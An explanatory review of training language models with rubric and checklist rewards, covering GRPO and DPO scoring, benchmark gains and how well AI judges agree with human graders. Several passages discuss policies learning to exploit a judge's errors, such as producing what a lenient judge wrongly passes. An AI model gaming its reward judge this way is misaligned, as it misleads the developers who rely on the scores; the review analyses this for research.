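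For example, a group might contain four Lisbon plans: the castle plan, the long plan, a complete plan that meets every criterion, and a short plan. The short plan names a café but climbs the castle steps without a rest, so it earns 0.33. The mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The complete plan is 0.33 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.33/0.24, or +1.41 when calculated from unrounded values. The table shows the advantages of all four plans under each scoring rule.

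| Plan | Weighted sum | Advantage, weighted sum | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, gated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | +1.41 | +1.73 | +1.35 |
| Castle steps, with rests | 0.67 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.96 |
| Flat but too long, no café | 0.67 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Castle steps, no rests | 0.33 | −1.41 | −0.58 | −0.96 |

With the weighted sum, training neither encourages nor discourages the castle plan or the long plan. All-or-nothing scoring discourages the usable long plan as much as the worst plan in the group. Only the gated sum encourages the long plan and discourages both plans that include a climb.

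The advantages also depend on the other plans in the group. If the castle plan were grouped with three plans that each scored 0.33, its weighted-sum advantage would be +1.73, and training would make plans like it more likely.

When every response in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that request. This happens whether the responses are all perfect or all terrible. All-or-nothing scoring makes ties more common. If the policy meets a whole rubric 5% of the time, about 44% of groups of 16 will contain no perfect response. To avoid requests that are too easy, Yu and colleagues sampled eight responses per question before training and kept only questions where at least one response got no credit on an essential criterion. In one dataset, this left 9,551 of 38,870 questions.

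Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of the weights. Suppose all four plans avoid hills, include rests and stay under 150 words, but only one names a café. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the plan with the café gets an advantage of +1.73. It would get the same advantage if it were instead the only plan to avoid hills and the plans matched on every other criterion. Weights matter only when responses in a group differ on more than one criterion, so once a policy reliably meets the essential criteria, optional ones can affect the updates as strongly as essential ones would.

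For the same reason, some differences between the formulas disappear during GRPO training. Dividing by the total weight doesn't change the advantages, because the same rubric applies to every response in a group. Penalizing a fault is also equivalent to rewarding its absence, provided the weights are the same size and no reward reaches the limit of 0 or 1. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) separates required criteria from bonus criteria, which add reward when met but carry no penalty when missed. In a GRPO group, however, missing a bonus that other responses earn still lowers a response's advantage.

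A single reward also doesn't show which criteria a response met, a problem that *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes as ambiguity. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns models that read images, standardises the scores on each positive criterion separately before combining them. Applying only that step to the four Lisbon plans gives the castle plan an advantage of about +0.05 and the long plan about −0.05. This breaks their tie but puts the castle plan, which is dangerous, slightly ahead, because standardising makes a rare failure count for more, and only one plan breaks the word limit while two climb hills.

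### Training on pairs with DPO

Viswanathan and colleagues collect all their responses before training begins and convert the scores into preferences:

1. The starting model writes two varied responses to each request.
2. The judge and any checking programs mark both responses on every criterion, and the importance weights combine the marks into an average for each response.
3. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one criterion.
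4. They label the response with the higher average "chosen" and the other "rejected", and train the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO compares the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model. For each response in a pair, the algorithm calculates how much more likely the policy is to write it than the frozen copy, as a difference of log probabilities. If c is this difference for the chosen response and d is the difference for the rejected one, training minimises

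loss = −log σ(β(c − d))

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the policy can move from the starting model. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability from the rejected response towards the chosen one.

This loss does not depend on the size of the gap between the two scores, so a pair that scores 95 and 20 counts the same as one that scores 71 and 70. The 40% filter does not always remove pairs with close overall scores, because it only checks for a large difference on a single criterion. The castle plan and the long plan differ completely on hills, so the filter would probably keep them, even though a small change in the judge's scores could decide which one is labelled "chosen". This may not matter much in practice. When Viswanathan and colleagues selected pairs by the gap in overall score instead, the results hardly changed unless they discarded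 the vast majority of pairs.

The method is offline preference training, although the paper calls it reinforcement learning. The policy never receives a reward for what it writes during training, so if it starts to make a new kind of mistake halfway through, none of the stored pairs will correct it. In the on-policy GRPO of Gunjal and colleagues, the judge scores new responses at every step and can penalise a new mistake as soon as it appears, provided the rubric covers it. However, the judge must run throughout training, and the policy has more opportunity to exploit the judge's errors.

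### What scoring costs

In offline training, judging uses by far the most compute. Viswanathan and colleagues needed 92 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors to score the responses, and about three hours on the same hardware to train each model. They acknowledge that many developers could not afford this.

On-policy scoring can be cheap if the run is small and the judge inexpensive. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 50 steps and paid about $12 for Gemini 3 Flash to judge the responses. Each step used 32 requests with eight responses per request, and the rubrics averaged 7.4 criteria, so the judge gave roughly 95,000 verdicts at about a hundredth of a cent each. It marked each criterion once per response, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues collected 25 marks for each.

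Collecting fewer marks saves time, though less than in proportion:

| Marks per criterion | Hours on eight H100s |
|---|---|
| 25 | 92 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 3 | 32 |

Models trained on fewer marks did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, their gains were less consistent, and they did significantly worse on content and situation constraints. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that noisy marks are good enough for most requirements, but that difficult or ambiguous ones need the steadier average of more marks.

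## Does training on rubrics make models follow requests better?

Experiments with rubric training nearly always report a higher score for the trained model. But if the judge that supplied the reward also grades the final test, a model that has only learned what that judge scores highly will seem to have improved. A gain is more convincing when the test is graded by a different judge model, a program that checks answers exactly, or people.

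### Checklists compared with other rewards

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* contains the broadest comparison of rewards. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WildChat instructions in six ways. In one, the model imitated responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The other five used DPO and differed in how they scored the pairs of responses. One used checklists, and two used existing reward models (Skywork, with 27 billion parameters, and ArmoRM, with 8 billion). The last two used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge without a checklist, one with an overall score and the other with separate ratings for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty.

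Besides the constraint benchmarks, the researchers used Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Both consist of ordinary requests and measure how often a judge prefers the model's response to GPT-4's.

| Training | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Imitation of the larger model | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 | 33.3 |
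| Judge, overall score | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Judge, four fixed qualities | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

The FollowBench score for the four-quality judge is doubtful. It should be about 70.1 based on its component scores, and three of those components match the overall-score judge's exactly, so someone probably copied a row incorrectly.

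The fairest comparison is between checklists and the judge's overall score, because both rewards came from the same model with nearly the same prompt. Checklists did better by 8.0 points on InFoBench, 5.0 on FollowBench, 3.6 on Arena-Hard and 7.4 on AlpacaEval. Without a checklist, the judge could miss obvious failures. For example, it gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled reply, but gave the garbled reply 0 when it had to answer the checklist's questions. The checklist reward also included the universal requirement and programs for checking replies, so the lists alone may not explain the whole difference.

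Skywork is a much stronger competitor. It beat checklists by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval and by half a point on Arena-Hard. Longer responses explain part of the AlpacaEval lead, which shrinks to 4.4 points after correcting for length. But the same correction leaves checklists less than a point above the starting model and behind ArmoRM and the four-quality judge. Skywork did worse on detailed constraints, lowering the FollowBench score by about two points. Checklists were the only reward that improved every benchmark. The paper's title is therefore fair for requests with many constraints but too broad for ordinary chat, where Skywork did better.

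Checklist training also worked less well on a model with no earlier instruction training. Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, checklist training raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but training the model to imitate WildChat responses raised the score to 55.8. On InFoBench, checklist training scored 80.5, one point higher than imitation. Developers usually train on example responses before they use any reward, so this weakness probably matters little in practice.

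### Which constraints improved

On FollowBench, which sorts constraints by type, training on checklists raised the share of responses that met all their constraints by 6.4 points for content, 4.0 for format, 3.4 for style and 1.9 for situation. Content constraints limit what a valid answer may cover. For example, a question about the Federal Reserve's next interest rate decision might ask the model to take recent inflation into account. Training with Skywork's rewards lowered the content score by 7.2 points. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists encourage a model to consider the whole instruction, while other rewards may let it focus on parts of it.

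The content result is less certain than it looks. All the content scores are multiples of 0.8, which would be consistent with a set of 125 test cases. If so, the 6.4-point gain amounts to eight cases. The content score fell below the starting model's when the researchers scored responses with the judge alone (55.2) or the programs alone (59.2). It is unclear why improving content would require the programs, which mostly check format.

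FollowBench provides better support for the suggestion that checklist training teaches models to attend to the whole instruction. The benchmark has five levels, each of which adds a constraint. Checklist training increased the share of responses that met every constraint by 1.2 points with one constraint and by 7.4 points with five, from 54.4% to 61.8%. A model that had learned to attend to the whole instruction should improve most when the instruction has the most parts.

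### A larger model and human-written test rubrics

He and colleagues trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. Their AdvancedIF benchmark has 1,645 prompts. Some are single requests with at least six instructions, some are long conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and some have system instructions, which a developer sets before the conversation starts. The annotator who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric, so the criteria are closer to the requester's intent than in most benchmarks. However, a paid annotator who invents a request has less at stake than someone who needs the answer. The researchers kept only prompts that a model had failed, so the benchmark is harder than everyday use.

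People could not write rubrics for all the training prompts, so the researchers trained one copy of Maverick to write them, using several thousand expert examples, and another copy to act as the judge. An unmodified Maverick was a poor judge, with an F1 score of 0.515 against human verdicts (F1 combines missed and false positives, and 1 is perfect agreement). Training on human verdicts raised the score to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723.

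The all-or-nothing reward raised the AdvancedIF average by 6.7 points, or roughly 110 more prompts across the benchmark, which is far too many to attribute to chance. The responses were graded by o3-mini rather than the training judge, so the gain did not come only from fitting the quirks of the training judge. But o3-mini agreed with people no better than the training judge did, and the two may share some errors.

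The gain was smaller on prompts from another source. The annotation company Surge wrote both the training prompts and AdvancedIF, which should make AdvancedIF a favourable test. On MultiChallenge, an independent benchmark of long conversations, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3. That is a difference of about eight of its 273 conversations, which could be due to chance. He and colleagues also did not train Maverick with a reward model or a rubric-free judge, so their experiment shows that rubric training improved a large model, but not that rubrics worked better than another reward would have.

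Rao and Callison-Burch took the 402 prompts for their small training run from AdvancedIF and set aside 81 for testing. On these 81, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30. The responses also became a third shorter, which is encouraging because policies trained by judge models often learn to write longer responses.

However, Rao and Callison-Burch tested ten saved versions of the model on the 81 prompts and reported the best one, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Gemini 3 Flash also supplied both the rewards and the test scores. As a check, they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini score them. The gain fell from 0.039 to 0.023, which is inconclusive because a difference at least that large would arise about a quarter of the time if training had no effect. Both the responses and the judge changed, so it is unclear which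 made the gain smaller.

### Medical answers and the generic rubric

Gunjal and colleagues report the largest headline gain over a rubric-free judge. After training on about 20,000 medical prompts, their best variant, which used implicit aggregation, scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a policy trained on a judge's scores without a rubric. This is a relative gain, so it would raise a score of 24 to about 31.

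The gain varies a lot with the set-up. It was 50% when the training prompts came from HealthBench itself. In an appendix that compares judges using the generated medical rubrics, the scores with the same judge were 27.9% and 25.3%, a relative gain of only 10%.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in the main experiment and also graded the HealthBench test. Physicians wrote the test criteria and language models wrote the training criteria, so the policy could not have learned the test criteria in training. But if GPT-4o-mini tends to accept a vague mention as meeting a criterion, a policy that exploits this will score well in both training and testing. The rival policy was also trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, so it could exploit such grading errors too. The rubric-trained policy had an extra advantage because its training, like the test, graded responses against a list of criteria.

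The appendix offers a partial check because it includes policies trained with three Qwen judges. If GPT-4o-mini also graded these policies, as it did those in the main results, then the test judge differed from the training judge.

| Training judge | With rubric | Without rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
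| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

Rubrics never reduced performance, and they helped the smallest judge most. But with the two larger Qwen judges, the gain was less than one point, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

The generic rubric that did worse than request-specific ones had four items, which covered whether the response was correct, complete, concise and practically useful. Gunjal and colleagues attribute its worse results to what these items missed, but it may also have done worse because it gave the judge less help with the answer. The request-specific rubrics drew on reference answers, and the generic one did not. For example, a request-specific rubric states the right dose of bicarbonate, while the judge has to work out the dose to apply an item such as "contains correct information". The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of tailoring the criteria with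 the benefit of giving the judge the answer.

### Tests that a program can score

Most of the gains are small on tests with exact scoring, which a judge's biases can't affect. IFEval has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Checklist training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average IFEval score by 1.3 points, while all five alternatives in the checklist experiment lowered it. Most of the improvement appears only under lenient scoring, which ignores minor differences in presentation. Under strict scoring, the share of prompts for which the model met every constraint rose from 72.5% to 72.6%, a difference of one prompt.

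The other experiments on instruction following give similar results. Llama 4 Maverick went from 89.9 to 90.0 on IFEval after He and colleagues trained it, though it had little room to improve. In the small experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, eight of IFEval's nine instruction types improved or held steady, but the overall change was not statistically significant. Since IFEval mostly tests format, a flat score there does not refute the larger gains on other benchmarks, but it means the evidence for those gains still depends on a judge model's scores.

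Exam questions can be scored exactly, and they measure something closer to the content of an answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained a separate policy on about 20,000 science prompts and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It scored up to 7% higher in relative terms than the policy trained on a plain judge score, which is just over two percentage points for a model that answers a third of the questions correctly. The gain is small, but the researchers measured it carefully, averaging ten runs and shuffling the answer options. It is also useful evidence of transfer, because the training rewarded written explanations and the test required only choosing the right option.

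Judge marks and exact scores differed much more in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers generated roughly 100,000 questions and rubrics from scientific and technical documents and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. The judge could read the source passage, but the model saw only the question. They then tested the model on new questions from the same collection, which the training judge marked, and on four exactly scored benchmarks.

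| Test | How it is scored | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions with rubrics | Training judge | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Exact answer | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Exact answer | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | Multiple choice | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple choice | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The training judge's marks on new questions nearly tripled, while the mathematics scores rose by one to three points. Part of this difference is expected, because the new questions resembled the training questions and the mathematics problems did not. The GPQA scores rose by over eight points, but they started at about the level of random guessing among four options. The trained model may have learned some science, or it may have become better at giving an answer in the expected form. GPQA-Diamond is also a subset of GPQA Main, so the two results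 are not independent. Bhattarai and colleagues ran the training only once and acknowledge they have not ruled out that the model learned to exploit the judge.

### Research plans judged by experts

The best evidence that people prefer the results of rubric training comes from an unusual kind of request. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, to write research plans. They built the requests and rubrics from published papers:

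1. A language model read a paper and wrote a research goal that the paper's authors could have started from, along with 15 criteria for a good plan.
2. Another model reduced the list to the ten best criteria.
3. The policy saw only the goal and wrote several plans.
4. A frozen copy of the starting model judged each plan. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost.

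The reward was the share of criteria a plan met, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words. The penalty matters because longer plans tend to cover more criteria and to impress judges.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained model and the starting model for 100 research goals. Three experts assessed each goal, and the work took 225 hours in total.

| What the experts compared | Trained model preferred |
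|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts' overall preference for the trained model's plans is too strong to be chance, but the improvement was modest. The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. All three experts preferred the same plan for only 33 of the 100 goals, and they chose the trained model's plan for 31 of those. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, they would be unanimous on about 37 goals. The trained model's plans were therefore usually a little better, and few were so much better that every expert noticed.

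The lower marks for clarity and feasibility matter to anyone who has to carry out the plan. A Lisbon itinerary could score higher in the same way, by adding a rest stop, a lift and a taxi for every difficulty until the family could no longer follow it. One of the general guidelines was supposed to discourage needless effort, but the judge applied it badly. During training, the judge's marks for efficiency rose while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, fell.

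This experiment also complicates the conclusion about generic criteria. Goel and colleagues trained a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model with different parts of the reward removed, then used Claude 4 Sonnet to measure the share of criteria that its plans met.

| Criteria used in the reward | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| No training | 12.0% |
| General guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Goal-specific criteria only | 19.8% |
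| Both | 29.7% |

Specific criteria and general guidelines each helped, neither did clearly better alone, and the combination worked best. The general guidelines may have succeeded here because the judge applied them to the part of the plan relevant to each specific criterion, instead of judging the response as a whole. Even the full reward seems to have taught the model general habits, since a version trained only on medical goals improved on machine-learning goals by 15%, according to three frontier models that graded the plans in place of experts.

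The experts also rated the criteria and considered 84% of them at least necessary for a good plan. Everyday requests are unlikely to have rubrics this good, since few come with a finished paper that shows how someone dealt with the problem. The human study compared the trained model only with the model before training. It confirms that training on these rubrics made the plans more useful, but a different reward might have done the same.

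### Use by developers

Several of these experiments took place at companies that build language models. Part of the checklist work happened at Apple, and AdvancedIF and the research-plan study come from Meta Superintelligence Labs. He and colleagues trained Maverick on Meta's internal reinforcement learning system, so the method works with the tools and model sizes of a large developer. Their paper does not show that Meta used the method for a released model.

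Released models provide some indirect evidence. Goel and colleagues cite the 2025 report from Moonshot AI's Kimi team as an example of using request-specific rubrics to improve writing, which fits what Shan and Shao found in the report on Kimi K2. But released models go through many kinds of training, so it is hard to tell from their overall quality how much the rubrics contributed.

In the checklist experiment, a 72-billion-parameter model judged the responses of a 7-billion-parameter policy, so some of the gain may have come from the larger model's knowledge. A developer training the strongest model available has no stronger judge. The research-plan study is closer to that situation because its judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, although other models wrote and selected the criteria. Goel and colleagues still used Claude 4 Sonnet to monitor progress and decide when to stop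 training, and they say a developer at the frontier would need human experts for those checks.

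## How well do rubric scores agree with human judgments?

Rubric scores can differ from human judgment because the judge marks a criterion differently from a person, or because the totals fail to rank the responses as people would even when every criterion is marked correctly. For example, the castle plan and the long plan both scored 0.67 without any marking errors, although nearly any family would choose the long one.

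### How far people agree on a criterion

People who grade the same response often disagree, which limits how well any judge can match them. For HealthBench, 186 physicians made 60,896 decisions about whether a response met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. Most cases had only two graders, so two physicians agreed about 78% of the time. Chance agreement is not much lower. The physicians gave a pass 77% of the time, and two of them grading at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), is therefore a little under 0.4.

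Differences in how strictly physicians mark explain little of this disagreement. The identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variation in marks and the identity of the criterion 15.8%, while most of the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, though missing information explained only about 3% of the disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty had no effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that a medical question is unsettled more easily than they can agree on what a patient left out.

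The decisions cover just 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations. Physicians might agree more often on a criterion written for one request, such as the one about the 150 mEq dose of bicarbonate, because it states exactly what to look for.

Borgohain and Mariathas also report HealthBench's own comparison of its judge, GPT-4.1, with the physicians. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.709, and HealthBench's developers concluded that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

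Macro-F1 is useful here because plain agreement flatters a lenient judge. With a pass rate of 77%, a judge that passed everything would agree with the physicians 77% of the time without catching a single failure. Macro-F1 scores passes and fails separately. For passes, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false passes + false fails)

F1 for fails uses the same formula, with correct fails in place of correct passes, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge that passes everything gets 0.87 for passes and 0 for fails, so its macro-F1 is about 0.44. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 82,500 criterion decisions from each of two groups of physicians, uses macro-F1 for the same reason.

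Judges trailed physicians by somewhat more in a later check. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, tested judges in English on 852 of the original physicians' marks. The judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. The marks come from only 52 conversations, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Which judges make which mistakes

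Physicians' time is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as their main reference. They compared candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote before any rubric training. A false pass is a criterion that the judge passed and the panel failed, and a false fail is the reverse. Figures are percentages of all criteria.

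| Judge | Agreement: medical | Agreement: science | False passes: medical | False passes: science | False fails: medical | False fails: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

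The weak judges mostly err by passing what they should fail. On medical prompts, Qwen3-30B-A3B made 37 false passes for every false fail. GPT-4o-mini was more balanced on medical prompts, but on science prompts its false passes outnumbered its false fails by more than four to one. False passes are worse for training because a policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* cites earlier work finding that false positive rewards often harm reinforcement learning more than false negatives do.

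A generous judge can still be useful, because if it is equally generous to every response in a group, the better ones score higher. Goel and colleagues used a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B as their judge, and experts still preferred the trained model's research plans.

The panel is a substitute for human judges, so Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against about 3,200 expert marks that they collected in each subject. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1 (here out of 100), GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medical prompts and 74.5 on science. GPT-4o-mini is therefore a weaker judge by the experts' marks too, but GPT-OSS-120B matched those marks about as well as the panel members did. The panel may have been wrong on some of the 8% of criteria where GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with it.

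Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The measures and responses differ, but the models seem to agree with each other much more than with the experts. The experts may have marked inconsistently, or the models may share mistakes. Shared mistakes are plausible because *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when a model clarified rubric wording without seeing any human labels, judges agreed more with each other but no more with people.

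### Judges compared directly with people

In other comparisons, good judges agreed with people on just under 90% of individual criteria. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two of the authors marked 664 criteria on responses from a training run, and GPT-OSS-20B, the judge used in that run, agreed with them on 89.3%. This test is particularly relevant because the responses came from a policy that was learning to satisfy the judge. Marks from independent annotators would be stronger evidence.

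*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour, also measured how often people agreed with one another. Its judge agreed with six annotators on 86.7% of comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%. The sample of 90 responses is too small to distinguish the two rates.

*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tested a much newer judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which agreed with annotators on 89.9% of 278 decisions. The judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators marked as failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that they marked as passed. It was too strict on safety criteria, where the annotators agreed with only 10 of its 17 fail verdicts. The researchers balanced the sample by criterion type and verdict, so these figures don't give the judge's error rate on the whole benchmark. Still, nothing in them suggests that newer models have removed the problem.

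Agreement can also drop sharply on an unfamiliar kind of task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight judges with physicians on five clinical tasks. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time, more often than physicians agreed with each other (77%). On another, which used landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. None of the eight judges agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with each other on all five tasks, so a developer can't assume that a judge validated on one kind of request will work on another.

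### Difficult criteria

Most criteria are easy to mark, which can hide how badly a judge does on the rest. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, built a test from the difficult ones:

1. Four judges marked whole rubrics in a single pass, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges marked each remaining criterion separately. The 2,034 on which they now agreed became the easy set.
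3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' explanations for the rest. The 1,452 criteria on which these two models agreed became the hard set.

The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on passes and on fails, so guessing earns 50%.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.2 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
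| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0 |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8 |

GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, did little better than guessing on the hard set. The top scorer, o3, had an advantage because it helped produce the labels. When two people checked 160 labels from the full benchmark, they agreed with 85% of them, so some of the judgments counted as errors are probably correct.

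The judges were particularly unreliable on criteria about keeping to a role and about format. GPT-4o judged the order of items correctly only 61% of the time, although a program could check many such criteria exactly.

Pan and colleagues also found that judges do better when they mark one criterion at a time. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% this way and 70.4% when it marked the whole list at once. But their benchmark exaggerates this advantage because it contains only criteria on which whole-list marking had produced a split. On ordinary medical criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found that marking each one separately changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points. Separate calls may therefore be worthwhile mainly for difficult criteria or weaker judges.

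The choice of judge can greatly change a benchmark result. When Pan and colleagues had different judges grade the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model met 55% of the criteria according to GPT-5.1 and 80% according to GPT-4o. The range narrowed to 62–74% when the judges graded each criterion separately and explained their reasoning first.

### Judges that favour their own model family

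A judge may also score responses from its own model family more leniently. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even when the criteria were objective. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two responses than when they marked responses against criteria. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced it.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured a similar effect in medicine. Judges using five criteria ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. Without the criteria, seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers, so the rubric did not cause the bias. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such preference when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 marked each other's answers. With either model as judge,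 the average scores for the two sets of answers differed by at most 0.012 out of 1. The test included only one model from each family, so it cannot rule out the bias in general.

A judge's bias toward its own model family matters most when it compares different models. In GRPO, every response in a group comes from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for the judge's family would raise all the rewards equally and leave the advantages unchanged. The policy could still increase its reward by moving closer to the judge's style, if the judge gives higher scores to that style.

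### Do the totals rank responses as people do?

Disagreements about single criteria do not necessarily average out in the total score. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' total scores for the same response differed by 0.235 on average, out of a maximum of 1. So even two experts using the same rubric could easily rank two similar responses in opposite orders.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested scoring methods on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is labelled as better. The table shows how often each method gave that response the higher score.

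| Scoring method | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklists | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

Checklists beat ArmoRM on Chat Hard, the more difficult conversational pairs, but did worse in every other category, including ordinary Chat, where ArmoRM scored 96.9 and checklists 90.0. The Safety score is probably low because a checklist written from a dangerous request tends to reward giving the requester what they wanted, so a refusal loses marks. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is not a substitute for safety training.

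Gunjal and colleagues got a more favourable result from a different test. They took 3,027 HealthBench prompts with clinician-approved answers and had o3 write a worse version of each answer. Judges of different sizes then rated both versions from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. Rubrics raised pairwise preference accuracy for every judge, and the smallest judges improved the most.

The pairs are artificial, however, because o3 was instructed to degrade an answer, for example by removing a safety warning, replacing specific advice with generalities or adding a subtle error. People then checked that the new version really was worse. Rubrics are well suited to catching such changes. If o3 deletes the recommended dose from the bicarbonate answer, the answer fails a criterion that requires that dose. Real responses more often differ in several ways, and one may be more complete while the other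 is clearer.

The writer of the best-performing rubrics also had the advantage of seeing a reference answer, apparently the same clinician-approved answer that the test used as the preferred response. Rubrics written without references are a fairer test. They did worse but still beat judging without a rubric, so the benefit did not come only from giving the judge the answer.

### Whether a checklist improves the judge

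The TICK paper reported in 2024 that generated checklists brought a judge's scores closer to human scores. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, using eight judges and six ways of writing checklists, including TICK's prompt with the examples removed. Each judge answered the checklist questions and then gave an overall verdict, so this method is closer to implicit aggregation than to a weighted sum.

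Checklists usually helped judges choose between two responses. On 885 pairs with human labels, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. Using a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts conflicted gave a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type.

When judges rated one response at a time, using checklists selectively did not significantly improve agreement with people in any of the 48 combinations. Half the judges agreed with people less when using the plainest kind of checklist than with any alternative, including no checklist. This is the more worrying result for reinforcement learning, where a judge normally scores each response separately.

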